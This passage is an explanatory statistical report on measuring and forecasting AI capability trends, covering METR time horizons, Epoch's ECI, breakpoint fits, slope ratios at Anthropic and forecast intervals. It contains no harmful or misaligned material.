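where t counts the improvements so far. Their estimate of β was −0.573, so doubling t shrinks the typical improvement by about a third. The first five typical improvements then add about twice as much as the next five. If records arrive at regular intervals, the trend bends even on a logit axis, where steady progress should make a straight line.

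The value of β also determines whether the total improvement has a limit. Below −1, the improvements shrink so fast that their sum is finite. At −0.573, the sum keeps growing, so Erdil and Sevilla saw no sign that benchmarks were nearing a floor. They still expected most benchmarks to have some error that no AI model could remove, which would eventually slow the improvements further.

Individual improvements varied widely in size. The random error had a standard deviation of about 1 on a natural log scale, so if the typical improvement is 0.1 logits, 95% of improvements fall between about 0.014 and 0.74 logits. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that jumps ten times larger than recent ones occur at most about once in 50 improvements. One unusually large record is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change in slope.

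They tested the formula by predicting the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks. Its error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement, on a measure that gives large misses extra weight. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%, and they could not tell from the data which was right.

Improvements between record-setting reasoning models on the ECI don't show the same shrinkage. After o1-mini, the first six improvements averaged 2.3 points and took 390 days in total, while the next six averaged 2.0 points and took 245 days. One likely reason is that the ECI adds harder benchmarks as AI models master the old ones, whereas the 2023 study followed each benchmark separately.

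### The pull of one early AI model

The leverage of a point measures how strongly it pulls the line towards itself:

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx.

An AI model's leverage, h, is how much the fitted line rises at that model's release date if the model's y value rises by 1. It is the sum of two terms. The first is the same for every model and reflects its equal share in setting the line's height. The second is larger for models released further from the average date, because they have more effect on the line's slope. In a straight-line fit, the leverages always add up to 2, because the fit estimates two numbers, the line's height and its slope.

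For GPT-4 in the five-model example, the leverage is 1/5 + 446,224/602,270 = 0.94.

| AI model left out | Its leverage | Doubling time without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 151 days |
| GPT-4 | 0.94 | 120 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.20 | 150 days |
| o3 | 0.22 | 152 days |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 153 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 153 days |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has by far the largest residual, but removing it changes the doubling time by only a day. GPT-4 has a small residual because it pulls the fitted line close to itself. If METR had mistakenly doubled GPT-4's horizon, the line at that date would rise by 0.94 doublings and the residual by only 0.06, so a plot of residuals would hardly reveal the mistake.

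METR's interval for GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. Moving GPT-4's value from one end to the other, with the other models' values fixed, changes the doubling time from 127 to 181 days. Doing the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes, only varies the doubling time between 150 and 153 days.

Removing GPT-4 doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining four AI models span only nine months, which makes the doubling time far less certain. A high-leverage point provides most of the information about the slope, so it needs careful measurement and, ideally, other early AI models in the fit.

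Errors in the oldest values matter less over a longer trend. METR (2026) argues that the slope is similar whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds. These values are 2.6 doublings apart, but there are about 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Even if those two AI models alone determined the slope, using 0.5 seconds instead of 3 would make it only about 20% steeper, and the AI models in between reduce the effect.

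Some early points also come from substitute models, because GPT-3 and the original GPT-3.5 were no longer available for testing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used models that OpenAI described as equivalent and plotted them at the original release dates. If the substitutes were better than the originals, those points are too high and the long trend is too flat.

### Choosing the start date

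The start date affects the fitted doubling time even when every measurement is correct. METR reported these doubling times in January 2026, some with 95% intervals. The last column extrapolates from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes to METR's one-month threshold of 167 hours, using the new suite's doubling time.

| AI models released since | Old task suite | New task suite | One-month horizon |
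|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

Changing only the start date moves the forecast by about 17 months. The rows also overlap, because the fit since 2019 includes the newer AI models. Its 196 days therefore averages slower early progress and faster recent progress.

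Starting the fit later captures the current pace better if progress has sped up, but it makes the estimate less certain. If releases are evenly spread, halving the period also halves the number of AI models, which cuts Sxx to an eighth and makes the slope's standard error 2.8 times as large. In its original paper, METR expressed low confidence in the 2024–2025 trend because it had only seven frontier models.

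A later start is easier to justify if there is a reason for it other than the slope it produces. Epoch AI separates reasoning from non-reasoning models, a distinction that doesn't depend on their scores. Its two trend lines also overlap in time, so a non-reasoning model released in early 2025 still counts toward the non-reasoning trend. The division isn't perfectly clean, because during the same months developers were also increasing reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer questions.

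The date of the speed-up is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI puts it in April 2024 for the ECI and October 2024 for METR's time horizons. A participant in the discussion of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* thought that the faster METR trend could start as late as about mid-2024. (Formal tests for a change of slope need to allow for this search over dates.)

Trying several start dates and reporting only the steepest slope biases the estimate toward faster progress. In the five-model example, dropping the oldest AI model makes progress look faster, but dropping the two oldest makes it look slower. An analyst can guard against this bias by showing the slope for every reasonable start date, or by fixing the date and waiting for new results. In March 2025, METR raised the possibility that the trend had been faster since 2024, so AI models released after that March were a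 fairer test of the idea than the ones that had suggested it.

### Are the points comparable?

A fit against release dates measures how fast new abilities reach the public, which may differ from how fast developers create them. A constant delay between the end of training and release shifts the line sideways without changing its slope, but a shrinking delay makes the slope steeper. For example, if the delay falls from eight months to two between two models released 36 months apart, their training finished 42 months apart, so the trend by release date is 17% steeper than the trend by training date.

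METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable AI models, because its capacity is limited and it tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess risks from AI autonomy. After its May 2026 update, the list still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which Epoch's September list places above every AI model released before it. For the new task suite, METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 AI models. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some needed major changes to their tools, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend much.

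Testers may also put more effort into getting the best performance from some AI models than from others. METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures before the main test. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR used the same scaffold for most models but modified it slightly for o1 and o1-preview. If newer models get more careful preparation than older ones did, part of the trend is due to that preparation.

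METR's switch from its own testing software, Vivaria, to a newer system, Inspect, shows how much the testing setup can change a trend's slope. METR ran five AI models on the old tasks with both systems.

| AI model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
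| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

A least-squares line through these values gives a doubling time of 122 days with Vivaria and 105 with Inspect. Much of the difference could be random, since only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates, and three models tested on the new tasks had nearly the same horizons in both systems. With only five models in the fit, random differences between test runs can noticeably change the slope.

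A new version of a benchmark can stretch the whole scale. Costa compared the horizons of seven AI models on METR's old and new suites and found that one doubling on the old suite corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Leaving out each AI model in turn gave values from 1.13 to 1.28, so the difference doesn't depend on any single model. Adding a constant to the logarithms of the old horizons would therefore not make the versions comparable. Seven AI models are a weak basis for a conversion, though, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models.

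METR's trend since 2019 combines results from both versions of its task suite. The values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from the old suite, so the unchanged doubling time of 196 days doesn't show that the long trend would stay the same if every model were measured on the new one.

The evidence also comes from few sources. In Costa's audit, 52 of 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's current time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the audit's 16 sources are about as diverse as 1.85 equally represented ones. The 52 results share tasks, testing procedures and a fitting method, so a flaw in any of these could affect them all. Leaving out one AI model at a time would not reveal such a flaw.

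## Is the trend one straight line?

METR's estimated doubling time fell from 196 to 89 days when the fit started in 2024 instead of 2019. That could mean progress sped up, or that a few recent AI models happened to score well. Analysts test for a real change of pace by fitting a line with a bend and checking whether the bend improves the fit by more than chance would.

### Fitting a line with a bend

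The usual two-piece line is

y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − τ).

τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before it and b + d after it, and the two pieces meet at τ. For any fixed τ, least squares finds a, b and d in the ordinary way. The analyst tries many values of τ and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals (RSS).

The bent line can never fit worse than the straight one, because it becomes the straight one when d is zero. Analysts therefore add a penalty for the extra parameters. Two common measures are

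AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k and BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n,

where n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters (2 for the straight line, 4 for the bent one). Lower is better. With more than seven points, BIC has the heavier penalty.

In the five-model example, the straight line has an RSS of 0.364 and the best bent line has 0.226. Bending the line lowers the first term of the AIC by 5 × ln(0.364/0.226) = 2.4 but raises the penalty by 4, so the straight line has the lower AIC.

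The example also shows that the date of a breakpoint can be very uncertain. Every breakpoint between the release of GPT-4 and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly two years later, gives exactly the same RSS.

| Breakpoint | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2023 | about 4 years | 120 days | 0.226 |
| 14 March 2024 | 241 days | 120 days | 0.226 |
| 3 November 2024 | 173 days | 120 days | 0.226 |

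The later piece of the trend line passes through the four AI models from 2025, and the earlier piece only has to connect it to GPT-4. The speed-up could be 12-fold or 1.4-fold, and the data can't show which.

AIC and BIC probably also favour the bent line a little too much. They count the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, but a search over thousands of dates can find whichever chance pattern in the residuals looks most like a bend.

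### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI applied this method to the ECI, using 149 AI models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. The search covered 5,000 possible dates and left out those near either end.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
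| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The bent line scored better than the straight line on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). The AIC figures imply that the bend reduced the squared error by about 42%. Epoch then resampled the record-holders 2,000 times, and the bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. This is decent evidence against one straight line, but it doesn't establish that a bent line is the right replacement. Epoch left a comparison with smooth exponential growth for later.

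The intervals for the two slopes don't overlap, but the interval for the breakpoint is 17 months wide. Every point on one side of the break helps determine that side's slope, but the date of the break depends mostly on the points near it. Moving the break by three months changes the line by at most 1.8 points (a quarter of the difference between the yearly slopes), and by less once the slopes are refitted. The scores from that period are uncertain by much more than that. Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, has a 90% interval from 118 to 131 in these data.

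The data also has no new records between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus, so the break could fall almost anywhere in that gap. The interval for the breakpoint starts three days after GPT-4's release.

The date of the break in METR's series is also uncertain. Epoch put the break in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%. In the LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, resampling gave break dates from early 2023 to mid-2024, all earlier than Epoch's.

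The breakpoint's date also depends on the assumption that the two pieces meet. In Epoch's September 2026 data, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning AI models are 4.7 points apart on the day the first reasoning models came out. If the reasoning line continued backwards, it would meet the other one in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. A line that can't jump has to bend before September 2024 to reach the higher level in time. A jump in September 2024 followed by faster progress would produce a similar estimate, so the April 2024 breakpoint doesn't mean that something happened in April.

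### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves instead of choosing between two lines. The list of curves runs from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

| Curve | Equation | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single straight line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning AI models | a + bt for each group | Can jump and change slope |
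| Line with at most one breakpoint | Chosen by BIC | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Approaches growth by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

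Epoch fitted these to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML V2. The mathematics index combines results on four sources of problems, including FrontierMath and school competition questions, using the same kind of S-curve as the ECI. Because the METR measure is already a logarithm, an exponential curve fitted to it means the horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking.

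To compare the curves, Epoch used expanding-window cross-validation, which works like a series of past forecasts:

1. Fit every curve to the data up to a starting date, such as June 2024 for the ECI.
2. Use each curve to predict the results of the following six months.
3. Record the typical size of the errors, squaring them first so that large misses count more.
4. Add the next observation to the data and repeat.
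5. Average the errors for each curve.

Epoch decided in advance to use six-month forecasts as the main test, but also tried other lengths, from just the next result to a full year. Testing curves by their forecasts requires no separate penalty for extra parameters, because a curve that has fitted noise will usually predict badly.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning AI models performed best across the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several accelerating curves also did well on each individual measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. There is strong evidence that progress has sped up since 2023, but only weak evidence for separate lines over an accelerating curve.

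On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Models on that test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect. The result is therefore a weak counterexample, but it fits Epoch's warning that the other three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. Progress on tasks without a clear right answer may not have sped up as much.

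The comparison has two weaknesses. Cross-validation kept the later scores out of each fit, but Epoch already knew the history when it chose which curves to compare. Nobody forecasting in June 2024 would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because the first ones came out that September, so the winning curve benefited somewhat from hindsight. The forecasts also covered less than two years, enough for only three non-overlapping six-month periods.

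The second weakness is that Epoch required all five smooth curves to be straight or to accelerate, so the comparison couldn't have found a smooth slowdown.

### Had progress already passed its peak?

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* proposed that progress was slowing. It fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. Growth on an S-curve is fastest at the inflection point, so the fit implied that the fastest progress was already over.

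This objection is useful against anyone who extends an exponential without considering alternatives, but later results fit it poorly. A symmetric S-curve that starts from zero reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. o3 and GPT-5, released on either side of that inflection date, had horizons of 121 and 214 minutes on METR's new suite. If the curve passed between them, its ceiling would be between about 240 and 430 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 719 minutes.

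That measurement is very uncertain, and METR's lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6, 320 minutes, is below the higher ceiling. However, the adjustments behind that estimate would probably also lower the other horizons, and therefore the ceiling.

The S-curve might instead describe the logarithm of the horizon, in which case the horizon should have doubled more slowly after June 2025. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 it doubled every 104 days, faster than the 151 days of the five-model line. The ECI shows no slowdown either. Its record rose by 14.6 points a year from o1-mini to o3-pro, which came out four days after the supposed inflection, and by 15.0 points a year from o3-pro to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

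None of this rules out a later plateau. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. Developers could increase that spending very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but they can't keep doing so once it makes up most of it. This prediction includes a cause and a rough date, so it is easier to test than an inflection point estimated from the shape of the curve alone.

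### Why curvature is so hard to measure

Epoch AI's 13 record-setting reasoning models span 21 months. An ordinary least-squares quadratic through Epoch AI's September scores has a slope that increases by 2.6 points per year each year, but the 95% interval for that increase runs from −2.9 to +8.1. Four curves whose slopes change at rates within that interval fit the data almost equally well.

| Curve | Yearly change in slope | Typical miss | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2027 | 9 June 2028 |
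|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | −2.9 | 1.2 points | 161 | 172 | 179 |
| Straight | 0 | 1.1 points | 162 | 176 | 190 |
| Best quadratic | +2.6 | 1.0 points | 163 | 180 | 201 |
| Strongly accelerating | +8.1 | 1.2 points | 164 | 189 | 222 |

On the date of the last record, the four curves are within about 2.5 points of each other, less than the width of the 90% interval for a single AI model's score. Two years later they are 43 points apart, more than twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Similarly, four different curves fit METR's existing horizon data about equally well and diverge only in the future.

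The reason is that a curve and a straight line stay close together over a short period. If n AI models are evenly spread over a period of length L, and they scatter around the trend with standard deviation σ, the standard errors are approximately

slope: 3.5σ / (L√n)

coefficient of t²: 13.4σ / (L²√n).

Halving the period a fit covers quadruples the error in the curvature but only doubles the error in the slope. If the number of AI models also halves, the error in the curvature grows 5.7-fold. An analyst who fits only recent AI models to see whether progress is speeding up therefore discards most of the information needed to tell.

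A longer period of data would help distinguish these curves much more than extra releases within the same 21 months. If records keep arriving at the same rate, the interval for the yearly change in slope would shrink from about ±5.5 points to about ±1 by March 2028. Until then, someone who prefers one of these curves needs a reason other than its fit, such as a theory of what limits progress.

### Slope ratios in Anthropic's system cards

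Anthropic uses a two-piece fit to check whether its own progress is speeding up, and publishes the results in system cards, its reports on the abilities and risks of new AI models. The fit uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, often called the AECI. According to the overview *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, along with Epoch's public data. Few results connect the internal and public tests, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

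The slope ratio is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it, so a ratio of 1 means the slope didn't change. Anthropic reported a ratio of 1.86 with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, but the ratio depends heavily on where the breakpoint is.

The trend line for Anthropic's models up to and including Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced about two months after Opus 4.6, was 5.8 points above that line.

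| Breakpoint | Slope after the break | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 points a year | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 points a year | 3.6 |

This simplified calculation nearly reproduces Anthropic's 1.86. Moving the break by ten weeks almost doubles the ratio. In both rows, all the acceleration comes from a single AI model.

One high score can reflect a lasting change in slope or a one-off step. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for the jump with Mythos. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times larger, and a much larger model could bring progress forward without changing the long-run pace. Training might also have started to produce general skills in carrying out long tasks, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Todd thought the larger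 size was among the likelier explanations but couldn't rule out the others.

The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't settle the question. It was only about 1 point above the old line, but it scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it didn't set a record and wasn't included in the slope ratio.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Results from later AI models added support for the later slope. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites published estimates of at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card and then about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card. METR's November study later estimated 1.9.

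The last two figures differ because METR included newer AI models that Anthropic hadn't released, while the Haiku card did not. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports this explanation from METR. The Indian Express lists three of these models under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. thezvi writes that the public AI models alone could support the one-off explanation, with a step at Mythos and no other change of pace, but the internal models don't fit it.

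Unreleased AI models have no release date. If a fit dated them by the end of training but older models by their release, the newest points would be too early and the later slope too steep.

METR investigated Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It examined internal benchmark scores, records of training compute and staffing, and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 comes from one index and one way of fitting it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included AI models from other developers. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic improves its AI models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

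Epoch's public scores suggest why other developers' AI models matter so much. The slopes below use only the best scores on three dates when Anthropic released models.

| Best ECI score | 29 February 2024 | 29 September 2025 | 9 June 2026 | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 126.5 | 146.9 | 162.5 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Any developer | 126.5 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 14.8 | 18.0 | 1.2 |

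Anthropic was 3 points behind in September 2025 and held the record in June 2026, so part of its speed-up on this index was catching up with OpenAI. This catching up also explains how Anthropic can show a strong acceleration while a straight line still describes Epoch's overall record well. The check is rough and uses few data points. Moving only the June score from one end of its 90% interval to the other changes Anthropic's ratio from 1.4 to 2.1.

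METR also warned that the AECI measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio even if recent progress is measured perfectly. For example, a recent slope of 26 points a year is 1.9 times a baseline of 13.6 but 1.6 times a baseline of 16.

A slope ratio doesn't show what caused a speed-up, so METR used other evidence for that. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees reported that the latest internal AI model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their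 answers, and because faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Outsiders can't repeat the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of it. METR could disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about the rest. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration at that time.

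Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish replied on the day of publication, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

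## How well do fitted trends predict later results?

A fair test of a trend uses a result that the analyst did not have when fitting it. The newest AI model in the five-model example is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The fitted line reaches 7.1 hours when extended to 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured 12 hours for that model. The prediction missed if 12 hours is further from the line than a new AI model can reasonably fall.

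### Two ranges around one line

At a date x₀ the line has the value ŷ₀ = a + bx₀. The 95% confidence interval for the line itself is

ŷ₀ ± q s √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx),

where s is the residual standard deviation and q is the multiple from Student's t distribution, 3.18 for five points. The 95% prediction interval for a single new AI model is

ŷ₀ ± q s √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx).

The term 1/n reflects uncertainty about the line's height. The last term reflects uncertainty about its slope and grows with distance from the average date. The 1 reflects the new AI model's scatter around the line. More data shrink the other two terms towards zero, but the 1 remains because even a perfectly known line doesn't pass through every point.

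| Date | Value on the line | Range for the line | Range for a new AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2025 (average date) | 71 minutes | factor of 1.4 either way | factor of 2.3 |
| 5 February 2026 | 7.1 hours | factor of 1.7 | factor of 2.5 |
| 26 December 2027 | 167 hours | factor of 3.1 | factor of 3.9 |

The prediction interval for February 2026 runs from 2.8 to 17.8 hours, and METR's measurement for Opus 4.6, 11 hours 59 minutes, is well inside it. The interval for the fitted line ends at 11 hours 51 minutes, so an analyst who mistakenly used it would have concluded that the forecast failed.

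### When does the line reach a working month?

METR's one-month threshold is 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is 13.29 on the base-2 log scale. The five-model line reaches that value on 26 December 2027, which is (13.29 − 1.717) / 0.00662 = 1,748 days after GPT-4's release.

That date is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, so it has the same problem as a doubling time. Fieller's method, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, avoids the division. It asks of each possible date whether the line could plausibly be at 167 hours then, and keeps the date if the answer is yes. On a chart, the interval is the stretch where a horizontal line at the threshold lies inside the curved band around the trend. With d as the number of days after the average date and Y as the threshold minus ȳ, the two ends are the solutions of

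(b² − q²s²/Sxx) d² − 2bY d + Y² − q²s²/n = 0.

Here Y is 7.15 and the solutions are 877 and 1,389 days, so the 95% interval for the crossing runs from 6 June 2027 to 30 October 2028. It starts about seven months before the central date and ends about ten months after it. A symmetric approximation would end in August 2028, two months too early.

This interval is for the date the line crosses 167 hours, not the date the first AI model reaches it. Adding the 1 for individual scatter gives a wider range, April 2027 through December 2028, for the dates on which a measurement of exactly 167 hours would be unsurprising. If several developers release AI models that scatter around the line, the first model to reach 167 hours would probably do so before the line crosses.

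Fieller's method makes it obvious when the data can't support a date.

| AI models in the fit | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All five | December 2027 | June 2027 to October 2028 |
| The four from 2025 | June 2027 | July 2026 to December 2036 |
| The newest three | January 2028 | September 2026 to no latest date |

The newest three set no latest date because, as before, their slope could be zero.

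### Why these ranges are too narrow

All these formulas hold the slope constant for the whole period, including the part still to come. If the pace had doubled right after Opus 4.5, the line would reach 167 hours in December 2026, six months before the five-model interval begins; if the pace had halved, it would get there in January 2030, 15 months after the interval ends. Neither change would be extraordinary, given how much METR's estimates of the doubling time have moved.

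METR's own forecast has the same limitation. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR estimated the crossing date by randomly perturbing its data 10,000 times for each of several sources of error, such as the choice of tasks, the choice of AI models and noise in the human times. The central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. (The paper's discussion ends the interval in mid-2030, but its introduction ends it in mid-2031.) But METR attributed most of its uncertainty to future changes in the trend and differences between its tasks and real work, neither of which the calculation included.

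If a trend's slope is allowed to change, the forecast depends heavily on how the slope changes. METR gives the example of a forecast by the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI progress. One parameter in the forecast sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. Changing only that parameter, within plausible values, moves the predicted arrival of an AI system that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to choose between those values.

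### Progress as a random walk

A line fitted by least squares treats each deviation as temporary. If one AI model is above the trend, the forecast for the next one still starts from the line. In a random walk with drift, a deviation is permanent, and the next step starts from wherever the last one ended:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + noise.

The drift μ is the average step. The forecast for τ steps ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift. Its errors grow with τ because new shocks add up and any error in the estimated drift is multiplied by τ.

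Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. If the analyst estimates the drift from m past yearly changes, the mean squared error, in units of the estimated variance of a yearly change, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks and would remain even if the drift were known exactly. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift, and the fraction in front corrects for having to estimate the noise. The square root of the whole expression is the typical error in units of one year's noise.

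| Years ahead | Drift from 5 changes | Drift from 16 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

They tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. For each one they pretended to be in some past year, estimated the drift from the previous five changes, and forecast every later year in the record up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

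The errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Changes in one year tended to continue into the next, which a plain random walk ignores. After Farmer and Lafond added one parameter for this, shared by all the technologies, the formula matched the errors well at nearly every distance. The good match is partly a result of choosing the parameter to fit those same errors, though one value had to fit 20 distances. Longer histories also gave better forecasts, up to 16 changes, the most they could test widely. This is evidence against discarding old data, at least for technologies that change at a fairly steady pace.

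Their sample makes trends look more reliable than they would be in real forecasting. They dropped 13 of the original 66 technologies because these had not improved significantly over the full record, which someone forecasting partway through couldn't have known. There were also signs that progress was slower than forecast when looking more than about 11 years ahead.

Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. The natural log of transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year with yearly noise of 0.24, while that of DNA sequencing costs fell by 0.84 with noise of 0.83. The natural log of the five-model time horizon grows by 1.68 a year, twice as fast as anything in the data, so there is no close precedent for how noisy it should be.

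Applying a random walk to the five AI models gives almost the same central forecast as the fitted line but a very different range. The drift from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 is one doubling every 151 days, and the central forecast reaches 167 hours on 16 December 2027, ten days before the line does. Because the models were released at uneven intervals, the noise has to grow with the number of days between releases. The 95% range for that date is a factor of about 96 either way, from under 2 hours to about 16,000 hours.

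That range is too wide. More than nine-tenths of the estimated noise comes from one pair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, whose horizons are a full doubling apart although OpenAI released o3 only 51 days later. The random walk treats that jump as a permanent shock and assumes similar shocks will recur, but much of the jump is probably measurement error, which doesn't accumulate. The line errs in the other direction by treating every deviation as temporary. The width of a realistic range is somewhere between a factor of 3.9 and a factor of 96, but five points are too few to determine where.

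Using training compute instead of time may not make forecasts much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production (Wright's law). In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors were in the same direction and of similar size. If the same holds for AI, a time-based forecast and a compute-based forecast that agree are not independent evidence.

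### Backtests on benchmark scores

Owen's 2024 study examined whether training compute could predict scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the study as finding good predictions for the overall score but not for individual tasks. Errors on individual tasks may partly cancel in the average, which would help explain the difference.

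Pimpale and colleagues then compared six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark. Two used an S-curve to predict the score directly from release date or training compute. The other four first used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. The measure was either PC-1, a weighted combination of scores on other benchmarks, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two AI answers.

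They tested the methods on 38 AI models and six benchmarks, using the same kind of expanding-window test as Epoch AI, with the AI models split by release date into four groups. The typical errors for the best AI models, in percentage points, were:

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

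Release date worked better than compute in both two-step versions, even though it was the worst predictor in a separate test on all 38 AI models (an error of 14.6 points, against 10.2 for compute). Small and large models come out in the same month, so release date is a poor predictor for an arbitrary model, but record-holders released at the same time tend to be alike.

The method that came first is probably less accurate than these errors suggest. There were few record-holders to predict, some test periods lasted only two months, and the lowest of six noisy average errors will tend to be too low. Pimpale and colleagues warn that the backtest provides little evidence about the accuracy of longer forecasts.

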